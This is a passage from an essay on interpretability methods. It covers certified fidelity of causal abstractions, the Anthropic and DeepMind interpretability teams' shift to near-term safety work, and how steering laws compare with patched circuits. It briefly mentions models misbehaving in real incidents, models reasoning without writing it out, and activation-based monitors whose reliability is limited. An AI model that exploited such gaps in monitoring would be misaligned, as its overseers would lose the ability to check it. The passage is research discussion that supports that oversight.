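The second version's agreement falls from 98 per cent in the mild test to 56 per cent under larger changes, so calling it "98 per cent faithful" without qualification would be misleading. Units chosen at random also score over 95 per cent in the mild test, so a high score there is weak evidence that someone has found the right structure.

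With an interval that accounts for how much the results vary, 93 tests were enough to certify at least 90 per cent fidelity for the version with merged units, compared with 1,219 for a simpler interval. Asiaee accepts that certification does not show whether an explanation has the right causal structure. It only guarantees the fidelity score for a stated family of interventions, and so addresses one form of Woodward's question about the range over which a relation is invariant.

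### Anthropic's change of priorities

Developers have also become less confident that they will fully explain a large model's mechanisms. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

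Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate a model's activations into text has gone better. Developers increasingly need these tools. They can't rely on reading a model's reasoning, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing it out. They also have to investigate real incidents in which models misbehaved. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

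This is a judgement about priorities, and it doesn't show that complete accounts are impossible. It isn't a move towards equations either, since the team still studies the inside of the model. But it weakens the practical case for the view that we must understand a mechanism before we can control it. Goel and colleagues changed Claude's answers after tracing one interaction, while most of the model was still unexplained.

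### Where equations and mechanisms merge

The two approaches have more similar strengths and weaknesses than the philosophical debate would suggest.

| Condition | Linearised recurrent network | Steering law | Circuit found by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulable variables | Yes, the state and the input | Yes, the push and the number of examples | Yes, the activations of each component |
| Correct causal direction | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the patched route may not be the one the network normally uses |
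| Invariance over the planned change | Near a fixed point, with the same input | For moderate pushes in a suitable layer | For the kind of change tested, which may not carry over to edits |
| Separability | Modes are independent while the linear equation holds | Pushes and examples add in log-odds, but side effects are unmeasured | Often poor, because components take part in several behaviours |

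A developer can use the steering law to work out how far to push, which a circuit alone doesn't show. The circuit shows possible places to push, and the steering law assumes that one has already been chosen. Goel and colleagues needed a mechanism to choose the refusal feature, but someone who wanted 80 per cent accuracy instead of 93 would also need to know how accuracy varies with c.

Causal abstraction largely removes the distinction between mechanistic and equation-based explanations. For example, "S = x + y, output = S + z" is both a mechanistic hypothesis about what a network computes and a structural causal model made up of two equations over variables that a researcher chose. Like any short equation, it leaves out nearly all of the network's activations. It counts as an account of the mechanism because S corresponds to particular activations in the network, so replacing the equation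 for S predicts what happens when someone changes those activations.

Researchers could test the steering law the same way. It treats the log-odds of a persona as a single quantity that both steering and examples change. If that quantity exists at one place in the model, copying it from a run with many examples into a run with none should change the answers by the amount the law predicts. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering works in only a few layers, which suggests where to look. They leave open whether changing specific neurons there would have predictable effects.
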